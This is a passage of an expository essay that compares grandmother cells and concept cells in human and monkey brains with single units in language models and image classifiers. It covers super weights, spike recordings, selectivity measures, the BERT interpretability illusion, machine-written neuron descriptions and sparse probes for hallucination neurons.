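The effects of removing a super weight are also too broad for a unit that represents one thing, because the removal disrupts nearly everything the model does. When Yu and colleagues removed super weights, models gave much more probability to common words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

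Damage to one component can make a whole model collapse even if its concepts have distributed representations. Each concept may be spread over thousands of units that all depend on that component to work properly. The collapse is therefore not evidence that concepts are represented locally, just as blindness after retinal damage is not evidence that the retina recognises faces.

### How widespread these weak points are

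Not all models with massive activations depend on them. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these activations to zero in a wide range of models. Perplexity rose from 7.26 to 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

Subramanian and colleagues confirmed that removing super weights ruins five models for which Yu and colleagues had published the weights' locations. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights of the relevant type and saw no measurable effect, so size alone is evidently a poor guide to a weight's importance. Those models may still have weak points. Removing the weights did not change the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five, but Owen and colleagues raised it from 9.07 to 6,249 by zeroing the model's massive activations.

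Some mixture-of-experts models have weak points too. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its average score fell from 70.2 to 55.0, while removing randomly chosen experts caused no loss. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found that zeroing single weights inside those three experts made a Qwen3 model incoherent. The other mixture-of-experts models in that small study still wrote coherent text after the same treatment.

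The apparent size of the damage can depend heavily on the measure. When Su and colleagues removed ten experts from DeepSeek-R1, its average score on difficult reasoning tasks fell from 75.6 to 1.8, but its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. In experiments by Subramanian and colleagues, damage to OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can pass such a test by assigning the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives, even if it can no longer write a sentence.

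Some critical units may have backups. Qin and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of neurons whose removal would severely impair a model, and found sets of 3 to 45 neurons in 21 models. Most of these "neurons" were outputs of *W*₂, which are coordinates of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, so they are not MLP neurons in the usual sense. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any three of the four critical ones raised perplexity from 17.9 to no more than 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Qin and colleagues interpret this as cooperation, but it could also mean that the four are redundant copies, any one of which is enough to keep the model working.

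Language models can also work without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed them by changing how the model rescales its activations between blocks, and the model was no worse at predicting text. They think massive activations and concentrated attention occur together largely as a by-product of transformer design. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) instead supports the view that extreme values line up with individual coordinates because of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

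## The grandmother cell and the evidence from human brains

The few units that can wreck a language model are indispensable, but they don't stand for any particular thing. A grandmother cell would have to stand for one thing and also help the brain to recognise it. Gross's *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* describes such a cell as one that responds only to a specific, complex and meaningful thing. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective cells exist but ask whether they affect behaviour. Together, these requirements give four conditions:

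1. Selectivity: the cell responds to the grandmother and not to the other people and things tested.
2. Invariance: it responds to her in any photograph and from any angle, and ideally to her name as well.
3. Exclusivity: it takes no part in representing anything else, including things that nobody has tested.
4. A role in recognition: the brain uses the cell's activity to recognise her.

Researchers can check selectivity and invariance by recording from a cell while showing pictures. Exclusivity is harder to establish because they cannot show every possible picture. They also cannot easily establish that the cell has a role in recognition by recording alone.

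In the early 1970s, Gross and colleagues reported the first candidate grandmother cells, neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex that fired selectively to hands or faces. Konorski took them as confirmation of his "gnostic" neurons. But even the most selective face cells usually fire weakly to other faces too. Gross concluded that they work in groups, with a particular face corresponding to a pattern of activity across a specialised population.

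### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, complains that critics attack a version of the hypothesis that nobody holds. In his version, some neurons stand for familiar categories, such as well-known people, objects and words. Each of these neurons responds most strongly to one category, and the brain identifies that category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. The units in Page's localist models work the same way.

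Bowers's main example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, who recorded from face cells in monkeys. Each cell's firing followed one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and about 200 cells together identified a face. They took this as evidence against cells for individual faces. Tsao said in an interview that the brain could not have a specialised cell for each of the world's six billion people. Bowers replies that the monkeys did not know the people in the pictures. A theory of how the brain recognises familiar faces does not predict a cell for a stranger, and it requires far fewer than six billion cells. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019), in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, extend this objection to the main body of evidence against the hypothesis.

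The complaint is fair, but it also limits what the hypothesis can explain. A brain that can tell strangers apart must have some other code for their faces, and Chang and Tsao's results suggest that this code is distributed. The brain may still add dedicated cells for the faces it knows. Work in monkeys gives this idea some support, since Gross notes that training can make inferotemporal cells highly specific to arbitrary objects.

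### Toast and tulips

Plaut and McClelland have a more general objection, which is that a theory of dedicated units needs a list of the things that get one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If each familiar thing has its own unit or set of units, the theory must specify which experiences count as experiences of the same thing.
2. This is easy for McClelland's maternal grandmother, who was one person. But people also recognise things they have never met before, such as the piece of toast that Bowers may have eaten on 28 February 2009. Nobody could have had a unit for that piece in advance, so some units must stand for classes, such as toast.
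3. Classes can be divided without end. Toast varies with the bread, the slicing, the toasting and the topping, and there are many kinds of tulip.
4. Wherever the theory stops dividing, a single unit will cover things whose differences matter on some occasions.
5. The theory could instead give a unit to every piece of toast a person has ever met, and let all of them contribute to recognising the next one. But then the knowledge of what toast looks like is spread over many units, so it is no longer local.

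A distributed code does not need such a list, because the patterns for two pieces of toast can overlap to any degree.

In a 2010 reply quoted in his later post, Bowers answers that the theory needs a unit only for each class of familiar things that a person treats as equivalent. McClelland would need a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he could identify it among other tulips. Otherwise, a general tulip unit at the top of the visual hierarchy may be enough, and the tulip's individual look could come from other cells active at the same time, at all levels of the hierarchy.

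This reply supplies the rule that the first step requires, and it stops the endless division, because nobody can identify endlessly many kinds of toast. It is also a substantial concession, because it leaves much of what we see to other cells. If McClelland notices that one tulip has a torn petal, he must be relying on cells other than the tulip unit, which does not convey this. If he learns to identify that tulip by its petal, a new unit has to become available for it. In Bowers's version, the brain has both a distributed representation of how a thing looks and a dedicated cell for what it is. The toast argument does not rule out such cells, so the question becomes whether anyone can find them.

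### Recording single cells in people

Researchers can record from single cells in people because of a treatment for epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of patients, and surgeons may consider removing the tissue where the seizures start. To find it, they sometimes implant electrodes and monitor the patient for days or weeks. Many of these electrodes go into the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

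*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record from single cells in patients' brains. Fine wires at the tip of an electrode pick up electrical pulses, or spikes, from nearby cells. Software sorts the spikes by shape to work out which cell produced each one. The patient looks at about 100 pictures, six times each, in a session of about half an hour. The pictures show celebrities, landmarks, animals and the patient's own relatives and friends, because cells in this region respond more readily to things that matter to the patient. If a cell responds to someone, the researchers can later show the patient different pictures of that person.

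Sorting the spikes matters because the most selective cells often fire very little. In one 16-minute recording from a single wire, a cell that responded to the Taj Mahal produced only about 1% of the 17,439 spikes. Its response could be seen only after software separated its spikes from the rest.

The best-known of these cells responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not to pictures of other people and things shown in the same session. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported it in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), along with similar cells for other people and landmarks. Some cells also responded to a person's written name, and a later study found responses to names spoken by a computer. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

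The invariance is striking, since a written name looks nothing like a face. The evidence for exclusivity is much weaker. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, though not to the other cast members. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name, but also to Dolph Lundgren. Both men played opponents of Sylvester Stallone in the *Rocky* films, yet the cell did not respond to Stallone. Another cell responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*

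Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute these combinations to associations the patients had formed through experience. In some experiments, a cell that responded to one of two pictures began responding to the other within hours after researchers paired them. Almost any cell could be said to stand for a single thing if researchers may choose the thing after seeing which pictures the cell responds to. A defender of grandmother cells could say, for example, that the Mr. T cell stands for "Rocky's opponents".

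### What a hundred pictures can rule out

Even a cell that responds to only one picture in a session may respond to many things outside it. Suppose a cell responds to 0.5% of everything a person knows. If researchers find one thing that activates it and then test 99 others chosen at random, the chance that it stays silent to all 99 is

0.995⁹⁹ ≈ 0.61

The cell will look like a grandmother cell about 61% of the time, but if the person knows 10,000 things, it responds to 50 of them.

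| Share of known things that activate the cell | Chance of silence to 99 others | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 50 |
| 1% | 37% | 100 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 500 |

A session of this size is enough to rule out that a cell responds to one thing in twenty, but barely enough to distinguish a cell that responds to a single thing from a cell that responds to ten. Testing more pictures helps only slowly. If a cell responds to just one other thing among 10,000, researchers would have to test 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. At 100 pictures per half hour, that would take more than 47 hours.

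Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. Let *a* be the fraction of known things that activate a cell, and suppose the cell responds to *s* of *S* pictures. If all values of *a* are equally likely beforehand, the probability density of *a* after the test is

(*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

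where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value is 1%. This is also the value an ideal grandmother cell would give, because a single cell tested on 100 pictures provides no finer resolution. Waydo and colleagues therefore extended the method to use all the cells in a session together, including those that responded to nothing.

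They applied it to 1,425 units (single cells, or small groups that the software could not separate) from 11 patients. With a strict criterion for a response, the average distribution for *a* peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. With a looser criterion, the peak was 0.70% and the mean was 1.2%. They concluded that *a* is most likely between 0.2% and 1%.

The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons, so 0.23% is a little over 2 million neurons for each item, and 0.54% is about 5 million. Assuming that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, Waydo and colleagues calculated that at 0.54% each neuron responds to some 50 to 150 of them. At these rates, the neurons could not all be dedicated to single items, because giving each of 10,000 items 2 million neurons of its own would take 20 billion neurons, twenty times as many as the region has.

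Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland point out that *a* is the fraction of distinct things a cell responds to. If *a* is 0.2% and a cell responds to only one thing, there can be only 500 things in total, far fewer than any person knows.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. An electrode may have more than 100 cells within range but typically picks up only a few, and the cells it misses may be the most selective. The pictures were also chosen to be familiar, which raises the response rate. For these reasons, Waydo and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound. But some of the unresponsive cells may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving half of them out raised the mean from 0.54% to 0.9%.

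Alternatively, the cells might signal whether something is familiar or recently seen, rather than what it is. In that case, Waydo and colleagues suggest, each cell might respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time. But each thing would still activate millions of cells.

### One kind of cell or two

The calculation also assumes that all the cells have the same *a*, but the recorded responses were concentrated in fewer cells than this assumption predicts. If *a* were 0.54% for every cell, an average session with 42 units and 88 pictures should have had about 16 responsive units, each responding to an average of 1.3 pictures. Waydo and colleagues found only about 8 responsive units per session, which together responded to about 16 pictures, an average of at least two each.

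Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, reanalysed the 2005 data without this assumption. They argue that a brain with grandmother cells must also have cells with a distributed code. The grandmother cells need to cover only the patterns worth remembering, but the brain has to represent whatever it might see, and the possible patterns far outnumber its cells.

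They illustrate this with a network that Baum, Moody and Wilczek proposed in 1988. In their version, 1,000 input units describe people, with 50 units active for each person. A memory cell for one person has a weight of 1 from each of that person's 50 units and 0 from the rest. The person's full description gives the cell an input of 50. An unrelated person's description shares about 5% of the active units, so it gives 2.5 on average, while a quarter of the right description gives 12.5. With a threshold of 10, the cell would respond to the partial description but rarely to anyone else. It could then turn on the remaining units for that person, completing the memory.

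Averaging across cells recorded from both layers of such a network is misleading. Suppose 5% of the cells have a distributed code and each responds to 10% of all things, while each of the other 95% responds to one thing in 10,000. The average cell then responds to about 0.5% of things, in line with the estimate by Waydo and colleagues, even though 95% of the cells are grandmother cells.

When Collins and Jin fitted two populations of cells to the recordings, less than about 5% of the cells belonged to the population with a distributed code. The rest responded much more rarely. After allowing for undetected silent cells, which might outnumber the reported ones by 30 to 1, they calculated that these rarely responding cells could code for 100,000 or more categories. That would be enough for every familiar person and object to have its own category.

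This analysis shows that the average is not enough to conclude that every cell responds to dozens of things, but it does not establish that grandmother cells exist. Most of the proposed grandmother cells have never been seen to respond to anything, which is equally consistent with their doing some other job. Collins and Jin also caution that a cell that seems to represent a person might instead represent a remembered episode in which that person appeared. Such a cell would also respond to other parts of the episode.

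### Stories and written names

If cells in this region represent combinations of a person and a situation, their responses should change when the person appears in a new story. Cells in the hippocampus of rodents and monkeys often change their responses with the environment or the task. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested for such changes in nine patients. For each session, they chose two people or places that had activated cells earlier and wrote two stories about each. In one story, for example, the patient meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu Falls.

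While the patients learned the stories, 33 of 737 units responded more strongly to one person or place than to the other. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person. When patients recalled the stories aloud, none of the 22 units available for analysis responded differently between the stories. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses were equivalent, and found that they were in at least 95% of cases. A decoder using all the recorded cells identified the person or place 84% of the time, but did no better than chance at identifying the story.

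These results strengthen the evidence for invariance, because the responses persisted when the story changed and when there was no picture of the person. They add little evidence about exclusivity, since each session compared only two people or places.

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, tested how many selective cells also respond to names. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients who learned a picture story in the evening and then slept. Of the 339 units that responded to at least one picture, Niediek and colleagues set aside 25 that responded to more than one. Of the remaining 314, only 86 also responded to the written name of what their picture showed:

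| Region | Units that responded to exactly one picture | Also responded to the written name |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 (32%) |
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 (43%) |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 (12%) |
| Total | 314 | 86 (27%) |

The 314 units are selective partly because the study excluded units that responded to several pictures. Each story also had at most 12 pictures. A cell that responds to 0.5% of all things has about a 95% chance of not responding to any of 11 others, so a unit that responds to only one picture may still respond to many things that were not shown. The responses to names are more informative. They provide a basic test of invariance, which fewer than a third of these apparently single-concept units passed.

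During recall, when the patient had to remember what came next, the selective units in the hippocampus and amygdala also fired more in the five seconds before their picture appeared as feedback. Their activity therefore did not depend on seeing anything related to the concept.

### Concepts or visual features

A cell that responds to several people may do so because the patient associates them, or because they look alike. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that some cells respond for the second reason. According to an earlier version, *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2020), these cells respond to several people whose faces lie close together in the activation space of a network trained to recognise faces. Such a cell would represent a range of visual appearance rather than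 a particular person.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the 2025 study showed each picture only once and counted a response if firing rose two standard deviations above its baseline. If baseline firing were normally distributed, about 2.3% of single trials would pass this threshold by chance, several times the 0.5% of things that an average cell may really respond to. They also describe the regions of feature space as arbitrary and convoluted, with weak responses to many faces inside them and strong responses to many outside. Finally, they argue that cells that responded to a single person did so too late for visual perception, after 438 milliseconds on average, and that this delay is more typical of memory.

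False positives alone are unlikely to explain the effect, because random errors would not favour faces that look alike. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* also reports a similar code for objects in general, based on 3,173 neurons in four experiments, and confirms it with new pictures. The timing does not settle the question either, because a late response could still depend on what a face looks like. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga's remaining objection is hard to dismiss. People who look alike may also be associated in the patient's mind, as two blonde actresses from the same series are, so a correlation with appearance does not show that appearance causes the response. A better test would use strangers who resemble the person the cell responds to most, since the patient has no associations with them.

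Written names offer another way to distinguish the explanations, because a name has none of the visual features of a face. The 86 units in the sleep study that responded to names must encode more than facial features. The other 228 might be the kind of cell that Cao and colleagues describe. Both kinds could exist in the same region, and researchers who used only photographs could easily confuse them.

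### Whether recognition depends on such cells

A cell might respond only to a grandmother and still contribute nothing to recognising her. Thomas and French compare it to an indicator light on a food-serving machine, whose colour shows which dish is coming but which the machine doesn't need in order to work. They distinguish cells with no connection to behaviour from "bottleneck" cells, through which nearly all the information needed for recognition passes. They think it most likely that grandmother cells influence behaviour alongside a much larger distributed population, so that losing them would make little difference.

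Their evidence comes partly from 219 cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys that were sorting pictures into trees and other things. A machine-learning method classified the pictures from the cells' activity with 83% accuracy. Removing the 57 cells that responded only to trees or only to other things did not significantly reduce the accuracy. Removing 49 cells that responded to both kinds of picture, but more strongly to one, reduced it greatly.

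This is weaker evidence against grandmother cells than it seems. None of the 57 selective cells responded to every picture in its preferred category, so none was a good detector of trees in general. Thomas and other colleagues had also excluded the cells from an analysis rather than disabling them in a monkey. The result therefore shows that the other cells carried enough information for the task, but not that the monkey's brain relied on them.

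Thomas and French also argue that if bottleneck cells existed, brain damage should sometimes leave a person unable to recognise one familiar person or object while sparing everything else. They found no such case. In a review of 79 patients with selective losses of knowledge, the losses affected whole categories, such as living things. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that neighbouring cells in the medial temporal lobe typically respond to unrelated things. If the cells for one grandmother are scattered among cells for other things, an injury could not remove them alone, whether or not recognition depends on them. Researchers can switch off a chosen neuron in a language model, but nobody has performed Lettvin's imaginary operation on a person.

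An actual operation on the patient known as H.M. provides better evidence. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides. H.M. could no longer form new memories of events, yet performed much like healthy people on tests of perception and general knowledge. Recognising familiar things therefore does not seem to require the region where researchers have found concept cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that these cells instead serve as building blocks for memories of events, linking people and places to details stored elsewhere in the brain.

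Bowers's hypothesis concerns the visual recognition of faces, objects and words, so Plaut and McClelland argue that responses in the hippocampus do not bear on it directly. The visual cortex is more relevant. Recordings from the fusiform gyrus, a part of the human visual cortex involved in recognising faces, have found cells that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. This is much less selective than responding to one particular person, as a grandmother cell would.

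## How selectivity is measured and how the measures mislead

Face cells in the fusiform gyrus are less selective than a grandmother cell would be, but how much less depends on the measure. Selectivity is easier to measure in artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit's response to a million images instead of one cell's response to a hundred. Even so, the same unit can count as selective by one standard measure and unselective by another.

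### A unit that usually fires for cats

Suppose a unit fires on 90% of cat images and on 1% of other images, and one image in 1,000 shows a cat. A million images then include 1,000 cats, and the unit fires on 900 of them. It also fires on 9,990 of the 999,000 other images. When it fires, the chance that the image shows a cat is only

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

In general, if a concept is present in a fraction *p* of inputs, and a unit fires on a fraction *r* of those inputs and a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of its firings that are right is

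*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In a test set where half the images show cats, 99% of the images that activate the same unit would show cats. To reach even 90% when cats are rare, the unit could fire on only about one in 10,000 of the images without cats.

The table gives this unit's scores on six common measures, counting its activation as 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't.

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers | Cat unit |
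|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Firings on cats ÷ all cats | How many cats does the unit catch? | 0.90 |
| Precision | Firings on cats ÷ all firings | How often does a firing mean a cat? | 0.08 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Firings on cats ÷ images that show a cat, make the unit fire, or both | How far do firings and cats coincide? | 0.08 |
| Class-mean selectivity | (mean for cats − mean for others) ÷ (sum of the two means) | Are activations higher for cats on average? | 0.98 |
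| AUROC | Chance that a random cat gets a higher activation than a random other image, counting ties as half | Do cats usually outrank other images? | 0.945 |
| Average precision | Precision among all images ranked at least as high as a given cat, averaged over all cats | Are cats concentrated at the top of the ranking? | 0.07 |

Recall, precision and IoU require a threshold above which a unit with graded activations counts as firing. AUROC and average precision instead use the full ranking of inputs by activation. For example, if the ranking is cat, dog, cat, dog, precision for cats is 1 at the first cat and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking has an average precision of about *p*, the fraction of inputs that contain the concept.

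In the most popular method, researchers sort the inputs by activation and look for something the top ten or twenty have in common. This amounts to estimating precision at a very high threshold. If cats happen to cause the ten strongest of the 10,890 firings, researchers who look at the top ten will see ten cats and none of the 9,990 false alarms.

### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

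In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. One AlexNet unit easily met a version of this standard, since 59 of its top 60 images were monarch butterflies. Its class-mean selectivity was 0.92, which means that monarch images activated it about 24 times as strongly, on average, as other images.

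But the photographs included 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 contained only about 5% of them. Another 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but also far more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that gave the highest informedness, which is recall minus the share of other images above the threshold. The unit scored 0.82 at that threshold, but about 99% of the images above it were not monarchs.

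They also measured the percentage of a category's images that activate a unit more strongly than every image from outside the category. A perfect local unit would score 100%. The best unit they found, another that preferred monarchs, scored 8%. Units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two newer classifiers were no better. To label a unit, Network Dissection requires an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.04 between the area where the unit is active and the area that the object covers.

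Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledged that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology. The butterfly unit does carry information about monarchs, which make up 0.17% of the photographs but 98% of the 60 that activate it most. A poor detector can still be a useful part of a distributed code, as broad units are in coarse coding.

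### Which measures can detect a wrong label

Since 2020, researchers have tested the measures themselves. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that fires for pets. On test images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires only for the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" has perfect precision because every firing is for an animal, and "dog" has perfect recall because the unit fires for every dog. Only "pet" gets an IoU of 1, while "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" gets 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Other papers also swap them, so published figures are easy to misread.

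Two checks build on the example. One removes a random half of the concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow. The other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, as if it were too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a pet, and a unit fires on exactly those images. If half the pet labels are removed, the unit fires on about 0.05% of the images now labelled as having no pet. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.9997 and the difference between the class means from 1 to 0.9995, while its IoU falls to 0.5. AUROC and the difference between means barely change because the concept is rare, and they would fall noticeably if it were common. If the number of images labelled as showing a pet is doubled instead, precision stays at 1 because every image the unit fires on is still labelled.

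Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five clearly passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under a precision-recall curve. Average precision with the unit as the detector was borderline. Plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and label agree, failed both. If only 0.1% of inputs contained cats, a unit that never fired would be 99.9% accurate as a cat detector.

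Even a suitable measure needs enough examples. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the error of several measures. With probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate of recall from *m* examples of the concept is off by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*)

If one image in 1,000 shows a cat, a collection of 10,000 images has only about ten cat images. With that many, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the estimated recall is within 0.43 of the true value, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would take about 740 cat images, or a collection of about 740,000 images. In simulations with a concept this rare, estimates of AUROC and recall were much less reliable than estimates of precision and IoU. Choosing the best label from a long list requires still more data, because each extra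 candidate is another chance for a wrong label to score well by luck.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

A large test set can still mislead if it all comes from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have found a clear meaning for the neuron.

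Such changes were common. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Bolukbasi and colleagues also showed annotators the top ten sentences for random directions, mixed with random sets of ten sentences:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% |
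| Random choice | 14% |

A visible pattern was therefore no evidence that the neuron's own axis was special. These "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not MLP neurons, so there was less reason to expect their axes to be special. The result still shows how easily top examples can suggest a meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours and have something in common, whether or not the direction represents it. Sentences from different sources also occupy different regions of the space, so each source supplies a different group of neighbours. People are also good at finding patterns, and one annotator found them in 56% of the sets and another in 92%.

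In any one dataset, about a quarter of word–neuron pairs showed a consistent trend, with the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, though this is far more than chance would produce. These stable trends mostly involved common words such as "can" and "is", which someone looking at ten sentences about songs would probably overlook.

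### Descriptions written by a machine

Researchers can't read the top examples of a million neurons themselves, so they have language models do it. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was given text that activated a neuron and wrote a short description. It then used the description alone to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect prediction would score 1.

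Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 neuron descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each description, and separately searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the fitting words activated the neuron, and only 50% of the activating words fitted the description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

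The original score missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "2000" and "2001" when it responds only to "2000". The five top excerpts will all contain "2000", as predicted, so the mistake shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.05%.

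Oikarinen and colleagues later confirmed that oversampling a neuron's top examples makes overly broad labels harder to detect. With evenly sampled inputs, correlation gave a lower score to an overly broad label for 99.9% of the neurons they tested. When half the inputs were top examples, that share fell to 60%.

Huang and colleagues also tried replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on a different input. If a neuron represented years, this should have changed how the model completed "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no such effect, even for neurons whose descriptions scored well. In newer models, a high score still does not rule out several meanings. *DUNE* (2026) examined a neuron in the small model Gemma 3 270M that responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, even though its description scored 0.93.

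### Probes that choose a few units

Another approach is to let a training procedure choose the units. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations. A common kind adds up weighted activations, as a unit does, and converts the total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). To make the probe use only a few units, researchers add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training then sets most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers report that the units with nonzero weights represent the concept.

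This conclusion is unreliable if several units carry the same information. Suppose two units have identical activations on every input. The probe's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 1 and 0 work as well as 0 and 1, or ½ and ½. The L1 penalty is 1 in all three cases, so neither the fit nor the penalty favours one unit over the other. If the units are nearly identical, small chance differences in the data determine which one gets the weight. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 1 for the first two choices and ½ for the third, so it favours spreading the weight over both units.

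Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether this affects a recent claim that a few neurons indicate when a model is making up an answer. They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then used probes to select between four and ten of the model's 348,160 neurons. These neurons helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for questions from web searches.

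The choice of neurons was much less reliable. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on random resamples of the same data, two selections shared on average 45–69% of the neurons that appeared in either. With an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the chosen neurons remained among the top ones. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

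A probe trained on trivia also worked on biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.87. The information about hallucination therefore seems to be real and partly shared across subjects, but spread over many similar neurons. A list of nine "hallucination neurons" is better understood as a sample from that larger group.

### The audit of August 2026

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined how much such choices affect claims that language models resemble brains. The audit covered 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion weights.

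One claim concerns neurons for numbers. Some neurons in animal brains respond most to a preferred number and less to numbers on either side, giving a bell-shaped curve. Others respond more and more, or less and less, as the number grows. Researchers looking for number neurons in a model might naturally choose those whose activation correlates most with the number. But take a neuron that responds to the numbers 1 to 5 with activations of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. Measured from the middle number, the five numbers are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and multiplying each by its activation gives

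(−2 × 0) + (−1 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (2 × 0) = 0

The correlation is zero, although the neuron is clearly tuned to 3. A search by linear correlation can find only neurons whose responses steadily rise or fall.

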